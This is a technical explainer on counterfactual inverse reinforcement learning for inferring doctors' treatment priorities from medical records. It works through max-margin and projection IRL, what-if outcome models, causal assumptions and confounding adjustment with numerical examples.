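# Inferring clinicians' priorities from medical records with "what if" outcomes

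## Explaining clinical decisions from records alone

A doctor who treats a cancer patient over many months must decide at each visit whether to give another round of treatment, which will probably shrink the tumour but also make the patient feel worse. Some doctors continue treatment where others would hold off. The hospital's records contain the scans, blood tests, doses and dates, but not the reasons for these decisions, such as how much nausea the doctor thought a given reduction in tumour volume was worth.

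Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for estimating that missing quantity. These methods take a set of observed decisions and infer a reward function, a numerical score that someone making those decisions could have been trying to maximise. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, adapted IRL to medicine with counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which the score depends on the predicted result of each treatment the doctor could have chosen. They introduced CIRL with the trade-off between controlling a tumour and limiting side effects, and we use the same example here to define the terms.

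### The tumour example in symbols

At each visit the doctor knows the patient's *history*, h, which consists of every measurement up to today and every earlier treatment. History matters because two patients with tumours of equal size may be in quite different positions if one tumour has grown for four visits and the other has halved. The *action*, a, is today's choice to treat or to wait. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action for a given history. If a doctor treats seven in ten patients with the same history, the doctor's policy gives treatment a probability of 0.7 for that history.

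The reward function R(h, a) scores an action taken after a history. In the example it is a weighted sum:

R(h, a) = w₁ × (tumour volume expected at the next visit under action a) + w₂ × (side effects expected at the next visit under action a)

The numbers w₁ and w₂ are the *reward weights*. For a doctor who would like both quantities to be zero, both weights are negative, so we compare their magnitudes to see which quantity matters more to the doctor. Suppose each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Treatment would leave this patient's tumour at 0.4 and the side effects at 0.5, while waiting would leave them at 0.6 and 0.2. With a weight of −0.7 on the tumour and −0.3 on side effects, treatment scores −0.43 and waiting scores −0.48, so the doctor treats. If the two weights are swapped, treatment scores −0.47 and waiting scores −0.32, so the doctor waits, although the patient and the predictions are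 the same. IRL works in the opposite direction, inferring the weights from a large number of decisions.

Doctors also look beyond the next visit. The *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later visits count. The model multiplies a reward t visits ahead by γ to the power t, so a side effect ten visits away keeps about 90% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and about 0.1% at γ = 0.5. A doctor who seems indifferent to late side effects may care little about side effects or little about the distant future. Bica and colleagues take γ as known, and fixing it in advance partly determines which explanation the analysis gives.

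The last term, *batch data*, means a fixed set of past records that the learner cannot add to by experimenting. Here, the records contain one sequence of measurements and treatments for each patient. In the model, the doctor who treated these patients tries to maximise the discounted total of the rewards but does not necessarily succeed.

### Copying decisions and explaining them

An analyst who only wanted to reproduce the doctor's choices could skip the reward function and use imitation learning, which fits a model that predicts actions directly from patient histories. Such a model can be useful and even readable. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025), for example, builds a treatment policy on an interpretable model of what clinicians did, to draw on the expertise in the data. For the cancer doctor, this kind of model might give the rule "treat if the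 tumour has grown at two visits in a row, unless the white cell count is low". The rule describes fairly well what the doctor reacts to, but it does not show whether the doctor holds back at low counts because of the danger of infection or because the drug works badly in such patients. IRL is used to infer those reasons, or what the expert "wishes to achieve", as Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019) put it in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*.

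Another argument for learning the reward is practical. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function still applies. Suppose a much better anti-nausea drug comes onto the market. A model that copies last year's prescriptions is now out of date, but the weight the doctor puts on nausea may well be unchanged, and anyone who knows it can work out that the doctor should now treat more often.

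The size of IRL's advantage over imitation depends on what else the learner knows. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) compared the two approaches on a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which a few regions carried rewards and 30% of attempted moves went astray. The IRL algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while a learner that simply repeated the expert's action in each cell needed far more. But the algorithm already had the rules of movement and an exact solver for the grid, and only the reward was unknown. Lee and colleagues tested a harder case on three standard control problems, where the learners had only recorded demonstrations. Two earlier IRL methods designed for fixed data did worse than plain imitation, and only Lee and colleagues' own method matched or beat it. Much of IRL's advantage seems to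 come from knowing where actions lead, which is hard to know in medicine.

### Where the early methods got their trial runs

Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, partly with an eye to modelling human and animal behaviour. The first algorithms came two years later, when Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal, meaning that no other policy would earn more. With a finite number of states, and an expert whose action in each state carries the label 1, the condition is that for every other action a

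(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward in each state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ are tables of the probabilities of moving from each state to every other under the expert's action and under the alternative. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the discounted total that the expert can expect from each state by carrying on as usual. So the condition says that the expert's action must lead, on average, to states at least as good as those the alternative leads to. (A reward of zero everywhere also meets the condition, which is the simplest case of a general ambiguity.)

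The table Pₐ is hard to fill in from medical records because, even for a tumour that the doctor treated, it must give the chances of each possible size at the next visit had the doctor waited.

Ng and Russell also gave an algorithm for the more realistic case in which the learner sees only a sample of the expert's behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer by Jordan Alexander, describes it as a loop in which the learner guesses a reward function, finds the best policy for it, estimates that policy's value by averaging over many randomly sampled trials, and adjusts the guess so that the expert's policy scores higher. The algorithm doesn't require a complete description of the expert's policy, but it does require an environment, real or simulated, in which to run the trials.

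Abbeel and Ng gave the approach the form that CIRL later took over. They assumed that the reward is linear, a weighted sum of known features, as in the tumour example. That makes the value of any policy easy to write down. Take each feature, add up its discounted total over the course of treatment, and average over patients. These averages are the policy's *feature expectations*, and the value of the policy is the sum of the feature expectations times the weights. Two policies with the same feature expectations are equally good whatever the weights are. The algorithm then goes as follows:

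1. Start with a randomly chosen policy and work out its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is smaller than a set tolerance.
4. Otherwise find the best policy for the new weights, work out its feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

The second step gives the approach its name, max-margin IRL. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds, and that a suitable mixture of the policies on the list then performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's unknown reward. They did not prove that the learned weights match the expert's, and they acknowledge that the algorithm may fail to recover the true reward. This hardly matters to an engineer who wants a car that drives well, but it is a serious limitation for someone trying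 to explain a doctor's decisions, because the weights are what they want to learn.

Their driving experiment still gives some reason for hope. One of the two drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm learned every style. The weight on collisions was about −0.08 for careful driving and +0.23 when the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible. These signs match the driver's intentions, but the experimenters knew those intentions beforehand, and nobody knows beforehand what a real clinician is trying to do.

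The expert's side of this calculation can be computed from records alone, by averaging the discounted features over past patients. The candidate policies need more than records, because Step 4 requires finding the best policy under a new set of weights and then working out the tumour sizes and side effects that would build up if doctors followed it. Abbeel and Ng could get both from their grid and their driving simulator.

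### Why a hospital offers neither a simulator nor a trial

No hospital could test the algorithm's candidate policies on patients to find out what its doctors value, because the first policy is random and the next few may be little better. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) calls it infeasible or even unethical to evaluate a policy on patients, and contrasts medicine with games and simulated robots, where exploration is fast and unconstrained. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026), on septic shock, which kills 270,000 people a year in the United States, still starts from the premise that learning by trial and error is costly or dangerous in such settings.

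A simulator would avoid the ethical problem. A rough one is easy to write for highway driving, but Lee and colleagues note that no accurate simulator of the human body exists. An analyst can fit one to the records, but the records come from the doctors' own policy. If those doctors nearly always treated fast-growing tumours, the records contain few that went untreated, so the model has little data for predicting what happens when a candidate policy departs from the doctors' usual practice. Riachi and colleagues warn that learning algorithms in this position tend to overestimate the value of combinations of patient state and treatment that are missing from the data.

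Lee and colleagues had already shown that IRL can work from batch data alone. Bica and colleagues criticised that line of work for two reasons. It assumed that the patient's current state includes everything relevant to the doctor's decision, which leaves out whether the tumour has been growing or shrinking. Its rewards were also often defined on the hidden layers of a neural network, so a clinician could not say what a weight of 0.4 referred to.

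### What would have happened otherwise

Their remedy was to build the reward from *what-if outcomes*. A what-if outcome, which statisticians call a potential outcome, is the outcome to expect if a patient with a given history received a given treatment. At every visit the cancer patient has two, one for treatment and one for waiting, but the records contain only the outcome of the doctor's actual choice. An *outcome model* fitted to the records has to predict the other. CIRL uses the model's predictions both as the features in the reward and in place of the missing simulator.

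Records can supply such predictions only under three assumptions, which Bica and colleagues take over from the statistics of cause and effect.

The first is *consistency*, which means that if the doctor gave the treatment, the outcome in the records is the what-if outcome for that treatment. This can fail when hospitals record different treatments under the same code. If "treated" covers both a full dose and a half dose, the model has no single treatment outcome to predict.

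*Overlap* requires every action to have some chance of being chosen for every patient history. If doctors always treat patients with a certain history, no record shows how waiting would affect them.

The last and most demanding assumption is that there are *no hidden confounders*, meaning that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. This is false if, for example, a doctor saw that a patient was frail, treated the patient less aggressively for that reason, and never recorded the frailty.

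When all three assumptions hold, the average result among treated patients with a given history is the what-if outcome of treatment for untreated patients with the same history. An analyst can estimate it by regression. Later sections cover what happens when the assumptions fail.

Overlap conflicts somewhat with the assumption that doctors maximise a reward function. A doctor who did so perfectly would nearly always make the same choice for the same history, leaving almost no comparison cases. Bica and colleagues answer that an expert policy with some randomness satisfies the condition. The method therefore needs doctors who pursue their goals consistently enough for those goals to be inferred from the data, but whose choices vary enough to show what the alternatives would have done.

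They also write that the causal assumptions do not constrain the IRL part of the method. That is correct in the sense that the algorithm will run on any features, but the weights it infers apply to whatever the outcome model predicts. If the model underestimates how well the drug works, a doctor who treats often will seem to care more about the tumour than they do.

### What the weights are for

Bica and colleagues have three uses in mind. One is auditing. A cancer department may say that it puts quality of life first for its oldest patients, and the reward weights would show whether its decisions match. Another is comparing institutions. Hospitals differ in how aggressively they treat the same disease, and raw treatment rates cannot show whether this is because their patients are sicker or because their priorities differ. Reward weights could in principle, because they describe choices relative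 to what each option would have done for that patient.

The third use is informing clinical guidelines. Bica and colleagues rightly suggest using the weights for this only in combination with data on how patients fared. If one hospital weighs tumour volume twice as heavily as another, the difference is no evidence of which hospital is right.

The aim here is to describe clinicians' decisions. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) separates this aim from the more common use of IRL as a step towards a machine that acts as well as the expert. Bica and colleagues claim only that doctors behave as if they held these weights. They don't assume that doctors compute what-if outcomes or really decide by a linear formula. The method would still assign weights to a junior doctor who strictly follows the department's protocol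 and has never thought about the trade-off.

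## Counterfactual inverse reinforcement learning step by step

Max-margin IRL requires the feature expectations (the discounted outcome totals) of candidate policies that no doctor has followed. Two choices at each of twenty visits give about a million possible treatment sequences, so hardly any recorded patient will have received the full sequence that a given candidate would prescribe. The candidate's totals therefore have to come from shorter stretches of the records.

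### Building long-run totals from single steps

Lee and colleagues did this with a *deep successor feature network*. The network takes a patient's current state s and a treatment a. It outputs an estimate of μ(s, a), the feature totals that would follow if the patient had that treatment now and the candidate policy made every later decision. These totals obey a simple equation:

μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ × the average of μ(s′, a′)

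φ(s, a) stands for today's features, s′ for the patient's next state and a′ for the treatment the candidate policy would choose in that state. Each recorded step supplies s, a and s′, and the network's current estimate of μ(s′, a′) stands in for everything afterwards. Training moves the left side towards the right side over many thousands of recorded steps. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the long-run reward of each action in much the same way, but it tracks one reward instead of a list of features and searches for the best policy instead of evaluating a fixed one.

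The network's estimate of μ(s′, a′) is little more than a guess when the candidate chooses a treatment a′ that doctors almost never gave in state s′, because hardly any recorded steps correct the estimate. The error then spreads back into the totals for earlier states. Lee and colleagues warn that the estimates become heavily biased when the candidate differs a lot from the doctors' policy, and that IRL may then fail to converge. Max-margin IRL normally begins with a random policy, so the worst estimates come in the first round, a difficulty known as the *cold-start problem*.

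Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with a policy close to the clinicians' own. They first trained an imitation network to predict both the clinician's action and the patient's next state. They then used the network's policy as the first candidate and took the features for the reward from its hidden layers.

### Vasopressors for sepsis

The main clinical test concerned sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The data covered 17,898 patients and came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Lee and colleagues divided each stay into at most 20 four-hour steps, with 46 measurements per step, and sorted the doses into five levels, including no drug.

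The learned policy chose the clinicians' dose level in 79% of held-out test decisions. This share, called action-matching accuracy, was 39% and 36% for two earlier batch IRL methods given the same starting policy and features, and about 20% for random choice. But the imitation network alone reached 80%, so the IRL stage did not improve accuracy. Lee and colleagues answer that their aim was to learn the reward. Because a policy that is optimal for the learned reward agrees with clinicians 79% of the time, the reward is a possible explanation of their choices, which an imitation network does not provide. The learned reward favoured a high dose over no dose when blood pressure was low, heart rate was high or platelet count was low, and clinical experts found these patterns sensible.

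This is encouraging, though it's hard to say how much of it came from the IRL stage. The loop started from a policy that already behaved like the clinicians, and it usually converged in fewer than five rounds. Without this warm start, the method did not converge on the sepsis data. The features also came from layers trained to predict the clinicians' doses, so the reward may partly reproduce the imitation policy.

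### A reward made of predicted outcomes

CIRL changes both the features and the source of the next state. Its reward is

R(h, a) = w · φ(h, a), where φ(h, a) = E[Y(a) | h]

Y(a) is the list of what-if outcomes at the next visit under treatment a, E[Y(a) | h] is their average for patients with history h, and the dot means "multiply each outcome by its weight and add the results". With two outcomes, this is the tumour formula from the previous section. The method uses only the outcome model's predictions, so any model that predicts outcomes from a history and a treatment will work.

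The absolute values of the weights must sum to at most 1. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the weights' signs and ratios are informative. The ratios also depend on units. If an analyst rescales tumour volume to run from 0 to 1, its weight refers to a change across the whole range. Doubling that range halves every rescaled volume, so the weight must double to express the same priorities.

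A treatment affects the reward only through its predicted outcomes. Two drugs with the same predicted outcomes get the same reward, even if one costs ten times as much or requires a daily trip to the hospital. A doctor who avoids the inconvenient drug for the patient's sake will look inconsistent unless the outcomes include inconvenience.

The doctors' feature expectations come straight from the records of N patients:

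μ_E = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(hₜ, aₜ)

The inner sum runs over one patient's visits and the outer sum over patients. The average is over real patients, but φ is the model's prediction for the treatment given, not the measurement that followed. When CIRL compares the doctors' totals with the candidates' totals, an error that affects all treatments alike will therefore mostly cancel because it appears in both, but an error that affects only treated patients will not.

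The inner sum stops when the patient's record ends. If tumour volume and side effects have negative weights, a short record accumulates fewer penalties than a long one, whether the patient recovered or died. For the reward to distinguish recovery from death, the analyst has to include an outcome that separates them.

### Counterfactual μ-learning

For the candidates, Bica and colleagues keep the step-by-step equation but take the next step from the outcome model. They call this *counterfactual μ-learning*. For a recorded history h and any treatment a, the model predicts the next measurements, and the algorithm appends the treatment and the prediction to the history:

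h′ = (h, a, E[Y(a) | h])

It then updates its estimate of the totals:

μ(h, a) ← μ(h, a) + α × (φ(h, a) + γ × the average of μ(h′, a′) − μ(h, a))

The average is over the treatments a′ that the candidate policy might choose at h′, and the learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate.

For the patient in the previous section, treatment would leave the tumour at 0.4 and side effects at 0.5. In this example, the current estimate of the long-run totals under treatment is (2.5, 2.5). The candidate policy would wait at the next visit, and the current estimate for waiting then is (3.0, 2.0). With γ = 0.9, the target is (0.4 + 0.9 × 3.0, 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.0) = (3.1, 2.3). With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, to (2.56, 2.48). In practice, the estimates are stored in a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one visit at a time, and training repeats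 the update 20,000 times on batches of 256 histories. CIRL averages the estimates over the patients' first visits to get a single pair of totals for the whole policy.

Unlike the successor feature network, the algorithm can try any treatment at any recorded history, including treatments the patient never had. Early in training it mostly picks treatments at random, so it corrects its estimates for every treatment. The first candidate can therefore be the best policy for random weights, with no warm start.

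Bica and colleagues place CIRL between two older approaches. A full simulator predicts a whole course of treatment step by step, so each error affects every later prediction. Q-learning from records uses only the recorded steps. CIRL predicts one visit ahead and uses the μ network to estimate the rest. But the predicted history h′ may resemble nothing in the data, and the network must then extrapolate from other patients. CIRL therefore reduces the cold-start problem but does not eliminate it, and much of what remains depends on the outcome model.

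CIRL has no safeguard against predictions that few records support. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, warn that prediction errors can compound in the inferred reward, and they penalise actions whose consequences their model predicts with low confidence. They gauge that confidence by fitting several models. They also prove that the data need to cover well only the situations and actions in the expert's behaviour, not all possible ones. Their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated robots. *BiCQL-ML* (2025) applies a similarly cautious approach to Q-learning.

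Such a penalty on rare treatments can make doctors' priorities harder to infer. A treatment may be rare in the records because doctors dislike its effects. If the penalty already explains why they avoid it, the analyst will learn less from the data about how strongly they dislike those effects.

### The best policy for each set of weights

CIRL also needs the best policy for each set of candidate weights, and it finds one by Q-learning with a second recurrent network. Q(h, a) is the long-run reward of giving treatment a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The update has the same shape as before:

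Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α × (R(h, a) + γ × max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a))

The maximum is over the treatments available at the next visit, and h′ is again the predicted history. The new candidate policy always picks the treatment with the highest Q.

This means each candidate treats either all patients with a given history or none of them. Doctors are more variable, and many other IRL methods model that variation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives the usual rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. Under this rule, a doctor who treats seven in ten patients with the same history values treatment at about 0.85 more than waiting, because the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3 is about 0.85. An even split would mean that the doctor values the two equally. In CIRL, such splits affect the weights only through the doctors' average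 totals.

Using an average as the next history is also a problem. Suppose treatment will shrink a tumour to 0.2 in half of patients and leave it at 0.8 in the other half, and the candidate policy treats again only if the tumour is above 0.6. Half the patients would receive a second round. But the predicted history contains a tumour of 0.5, which no patient has, so the policy waits. If a second round brings side effects of 0.5 and waiting brings 0.2, the true average side effect is 0.35, but the calculation gives 0.2.

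Wan, Abbas and colleagues (2019) showed in *Planning with Expectation Models* that this shortcut of evaluating a policy from the average next state loses nothing if the value estimate is a linear function of the features describing that state. A recurrent network is not linear in general. In *Planning with Expectation Models for Control*, Kudashkina, Wan and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis to finding the best policy. They proved that planning with average next states must update the values of states, whereas Q-learning updates the values of actions.

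Because the Q-learning update takes a maximum over actions, using the average response can give a different value from averaging over the possible responses. Suppose good and poor responses are equally likely. After a good response, waiting is worth −1 and treating is worth −3. After a poor response, waiting is worth −5 and treating is worth −3. A doctor who sees the response first waits after a good one and treats after a poor one, for an average of −2. If the values change linearly with tumour size, both choices are worth −3 at the average response, so the update uses −3 and leaves out the benefit of seeing how the patient responds before deciding. CIRL may then have to exaggerate the weight on the tumour to explain how often doctors start treatment.

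It is unclear how much this distorts real cases. The error is small when outcomes are nearly certain, as they were for Bica and colleagues' simulated patients. The simulated tumours could reach a volume of 50, while the random variation per visit had a standard deviation of only 0.1. Real patients' responses to cancer drugs vary far more.

### One projection, with numbers

CIRL chooses new weights by the *projection method*, a simpler version of max-margin IRL that Abbeel and Ng introduced alongside the original. The method keeps track of the point that best matches the doctors' feature expectations so far, and sets the next weights to the doctors' feature expectations minus that point.

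Suppose the doctors' feature expectations for tumour volume and side effects are (2, 5), and the first policy, the best one for some random weights, has (6, 3). The running point starts at (6, 3). The first weights are

(2, 5) − (6, 3) = (−4, 2)

At this stage, the weight on side effects is positive only because the first policy produces fewer of them than the doctors do, so the next candidate should produce more. It doesn't mean the doctors want side effects. Q-learning then returns an aggressive policy with feature expectations (1, 8).

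By mixing the two policies an analyst can reach any point on the straight line between (6, 3) and (1, 8). The projection finds the point on that line closest to the doctors. The step from the first policy to the second is (−5, 5), and the step from the first policy to the doctors is (−4, 2). The fraction of the way to go is the dot product of the two steps divided by the squared length of the first:

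((−5) × (−4) + 5 × 2) / ((−5)² + 5²) = 30/50 = 0.6

Moving 0.6 of the way from (6, 3) to (1, 8) gives the new running point, (3, 6). The new weights are (2, 5) − (3, 6) = (−1, −1), which we scale to (−0.5, −0.5) so that their absolute values add up to 1. Both weights are now negative and equal, so the doctors appear to care equally about the two outcomes.

Under these reward weights from the projection, both earlier policies score −9 and the doctors score −7, so the doctors outscore each policy by 2.

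In the next round, suppose the best policy for the weights (−1, −1) has feature expectations (3, 3). The same calculation moves the running point a third of the way from (3, 6) to (3, 3), which gives (3, 5).

| Round | Weights | New policy's totals | Its distance from the doctors | Running point | Its distance from the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | random | (6, 3) | 4.47 | (6, 3) | 4.47 |
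| 1 | (−4, 2) | (1, 8) | 3.16 | (3, 6) | 1.41 |
| 2 | (−1, −1) | (3, 3) | 2.24 | (3, 5) | 1.00 |

The next weights would be (−1, 0), which give side effects no weight. The running point gets steadily closer to the doctors' point, even though the weights vary widely from step to step.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) helps explain the swings. It identifies the projection method as a case of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a general method for minimizing a function over a bounded region. Here the function is the distance to the doctors' totals, and the weights in each round give the direction of steepest descent. Close to the doctors' totals, this vector of weights becomes very short, so small errors in the estimated totals can change its direction a lot.

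### When the loop stops and what it returns

CIRL stops when the running point is within 0.001 of the doctors' feature expectations, or after 50 rounds. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee gives little support to the limit of 50. With k features and a tolerance of ε, they proved that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1 − γ)ε))

For two features, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the worst-case bound is more than 200 billion rounds. Abbeel and Ng ran their driving experiment for only 30 rounds and then picked a policy by inspection. Their proof also assumes exact feature expectations and an exact solver, while CIRL approximates both with neural networks.

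The tolerance of 0.001 is probably too small for this amount of data. If the discounted totals have a standard deviation of 2 across patients, their average over 10,000 patients has a standard error of 0.02, which is twenty times the tolerance. Matching the average to within 0.001 would therefore fit random variation in the sample as well as the doctors' behaviour.

At the end, CIRL returns all the policies it has tried and one reward function. The weights in that function are the ones that produced the policy whose feature expectations are closest to the doctors'. In the example, stopping after round 2 returns the weights (−0.5, −0.5), because their policy, with feature expectations (3, 3), is the closest of the three. If the limit had been one round, the closest policy would have been the one at (1, 8), and CIRL would have returned (−0.67, 0.33), which would have suggested that the doctors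 like side effects. An analyst should therefore check how far the closest policy is from the doctors' before interpreting the weights.

A mixture of the policies can also come closer to the doctors than any single policy. A final calculation searches all possible mixtures for the nearest one. In the example, it assigns about 41% to the policy at (1, 8) and 59% to the one at (3, 3). Their weighted average is (2.17, 5.07), which is only 0.19 from the doctors and much closer than the running point. To follow the mixture, one would draw a policy at random for each new patient and keep to it throughout, since the averages come out right only if the draw happens once per patient.

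The distance between the mixture's feature expectations and the doctors' also limits how much worse the mixture can be. If that distance is at most ε, the values of the mixture and the doctors' policy differ by at most ε for any weight vector of length 1 or less. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook treatment, therefore only requires the learner to match the feature expectations. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) goes further and adjusts the policy directly until its totals match the expert's, without fitting an explicit reward.

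However, CIRL's users want the weights, which they can't get from the mixture. In the example, 41% of patients would be treated under a policy designed for doctors who like side effects, though no doctor in the department does. The explanation therefore relies on the nearest single policy. Bica and colleagues give experimental evidence, but no proof, that this policy's weights resemble the doctors' true ones.

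### What a linear reward cannot express

CIRL's reward applies the weights to an average outcome. It would make no difference to apply them to each possible outcome and average afterwards, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages:

w · E[Y(a) | h] = E[w · Y(a) | h]

This makes the reward easy to read, and it also limits what the reward can describe.

A linear reward cannot express a preferred range. A doctor giving insulin wants a blood sugar of about 6 millimoles per litre and regards both 3 and 15 as dangerous. A linear reward has a single weight for blood sugar, so of these three values, 3 scores highest if the weight is negative and 15 scores highest if it is positive.

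A linear reward also cannot express caution about risk. Suppose one cancer drug, A, always leaves the tumour at 0.4, while another, B, leaves it at 0.1 in half of patients and 0.7 in the other half. Both average 0.4, so a linear reward scores them equally on tumour control. Suppose also that A causes side effects of 0.5 and B causes 0.4, but a cautious doctor chooses A because it is more reliable. Looking one visit ahead, a linear reward can favour A only by giving side effects a positive weight, which misrepresents the doctor's caution as a preference for side effects.

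CIRL also fits one set of weights to all visits and patients in the data. If a doctor puts comfort first near the end of life, or worries about side effects only once the tumour is under control, the weights will be a compromise between the doctor's priorities at different times. To check whether a department puts quality of life first for its oldest patients, an analyst would have to run CIRL on those patients separately.

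Bica and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards and fixed weights are limitations, and suggest using medical knowledge to define features that are non-linear functions of the predicted outcomes. With such features, it matters whether the feature is calculated before or after averaging the outcomes. Take a feature that equals 1 if the tumour size is above 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Applied to the average outcome, it gives 0 for both drugs, because both averages are 0.4, so it can't explain why the cautious doctor chooses drug A. Applied to each possible outcome before averaging, it gives 0 for drug A and 0.5 for drug B, and a negative weight on it explains the choice. This requires an outcome model that predicts the chance of a large tumour under each treatment, not just the average size. The later intensive care cases on low blood pressure compare linear and non-linear rewards.

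## Predicting the outcome of a treatment that was not given

To predict the result of an option a doctor turned down, CIRL's outcome model has to rely on patients who got that option, and they usually differ from the patient in question.

### When treated patients fare worse

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients, 100 with severe disease and 100 with mild disease. Doctors treated 80 of the severe cases and 20 of the mild ones. The treatment cuts the risk of a bad outcome from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 20% to 10% in mild ones.

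| | Treated | Bad outcomes | Untreated | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 34 (34%) | 100 | 26 (26%) |

Treatment helps both groups, yet the treated patients did worse overall because most of them were severely ill to begin with. A model with treatment as its only input would estimate that treatment raises the risk by 8 percentage points. Comparing patients of equal severity and then averaging over everyone corrects this error. If doctors treated all 200 patients, the risk would be halfway between 40% and 10%, or 25%. If they treated nobody, it would be halfway between 50% and 20%, or 35%. Treatment therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points.

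With the unadjusted predictions, CIRL's estimates of doctors' priorities would be badly wrong. Doctors who treat would seem to be choosing a higher risk of harm, and CIRL could fit those choices only by giving bad outcomes a positive weight or by assigning the treatment some other benefit.

### When one treatment changes the next decision

Adjusting once for severity is enough when there is a single decision, but over a course of treatment severity changes, partly because of earlier treatment. A *time-dependent confounder* is a measurement that past treatment affects and that influences both the next treatment and the outcome. Bica, Jordon and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations*, give the example of a white blood cell count. Doctors give treatment A when the count has been abnormal for some time, and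 an earlier treatment B affected the count. If patients with abnormal counts are more likely to die, treatment A will look harmful.

A two-visit example shows why the usual adjustment no longer works. In it, doctors treat a random half of 400 similar patients at the first visit. By the second visit, 25% of the treated patients have a large tumour, compared with 75% of the others. Doctors then treat 80% of the patients with large tumours and 20% of those with small ones. The final risks are those in the table above, with "large" in place of "severe" and "small" in place of "mild", so the first treatment affects the final risk only by shrinking tumours.

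If everyone had treatment at both visits, a quarter of patients would face a risk of 40% and the rest a risk of 10%, for an average of 17.5%. If everyone waited at the first visit and had treatment at the second, the average would be 32.5%. Treatment at the first visit therefore lowers the average risk by 15 percentage points.

Of the 70 patients who had both treatments, 40 had large tumours and 30 had small ones. Nineteen of the 70 had a bad outcome, so an analyst who used only their records would estimate the risk at 27% instead of 17.5%. The estimate is too high because the second treatment went mostly to patients who had responded poorly to the first. Adding tumour size at the second visit to a single regression doesn't help, because the first treatment changed tumour size and the regression holds it constant. Among patients with large tumours at that visit, the risk is the same whether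 or not they had the first treatment, so the regression estimates that the first treatment has no effect. *Adaptive Orthogonalization for Stable Estimation of the Effects of Time-Varying Treatments* (2025) gives the same warning about any one-step adjustment, whether by regression, matching or weighting.

*G-computation*, a method from epidemiology, gets the right answer by working backwards. It first estimates the risk for each tumour size under the second treatment (40% and 10%), then averages these risks over the tumour sizes that follow the first treatment (25% large, 75% small), which gives 17.5%.

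CIRL's updates have a similar structure, since they use the outcome model for only one visit at a time. For a prediction one visit ahead, the outcome is the next tumour size, so there is no later measurement to adjust for. Regression on the full history should therefore be enough under the three causal assumptions, but Bica and colleagues warn that standard supervised learning will be biased by the doctors' policy. Both can be true if the problem is limited data, because a regression fits best where it has many examples, and how many it has of each treatment for a given history depends on what the doctors usually prescribed.

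### Weighting and balancing

The older correction is *inverse probability weighting*, which weights each patient by one divided by their probability of getting the treatment they got. In the 200-patient example, severe patients had an 80% chance of treatment, so each treated severe patient counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. Mild patients had a 20% chance, so each treated mild patient counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The 80 treated severe patients then count as 100, as do the 20 treated mild patients. Bad outcomes occurred in 32 of the treated severe patients and 2 of the treated mild ones, so the weighted total is 32 × 1.25 + 2 × 5 = 50 out of 200, or 25%, which is the correct risk under treatment.

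The weakness of this method is that a few patients can change the estimate substantially. One more bad outcome among the treated mild patients would raise it by 2.5 points. If doctors had treated only 2% of mild patients, each treated one would count as 50, and a single bad outcome would shift the estimate by 25 points. The weights also multiply across visits, so in the two-visit example, a patient who had both treatments counts as 2.5 if the tumour was large at the second visit and as 10 if it was small.

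CIRL's experiments use a different approach, the Counterfactual Recurrent Network (CRN) of Bica, Jordon and colleagues. A recurrent network condenses the patient's history into a list of numbers, called a representation. From this list, one small network predicts the next outcome and another predicts which treatment the doctor chose. Training makes both predictors as accurate as possible, but it adjusts the representation to minimise

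outcome error − λ × treatment-prediction error

so that the representation is useful for predicting the outcome and useless for predicting the treatment. The number λ sets the balance between these aims. A representation is *balanced* if it has the same distribution among patients on every treatment, and the treatment part of the training reaches its optimum exactly when this is true. The idea is that an outcome predictor can't pick up the doctors' habits from a representation that contains no trace of them.

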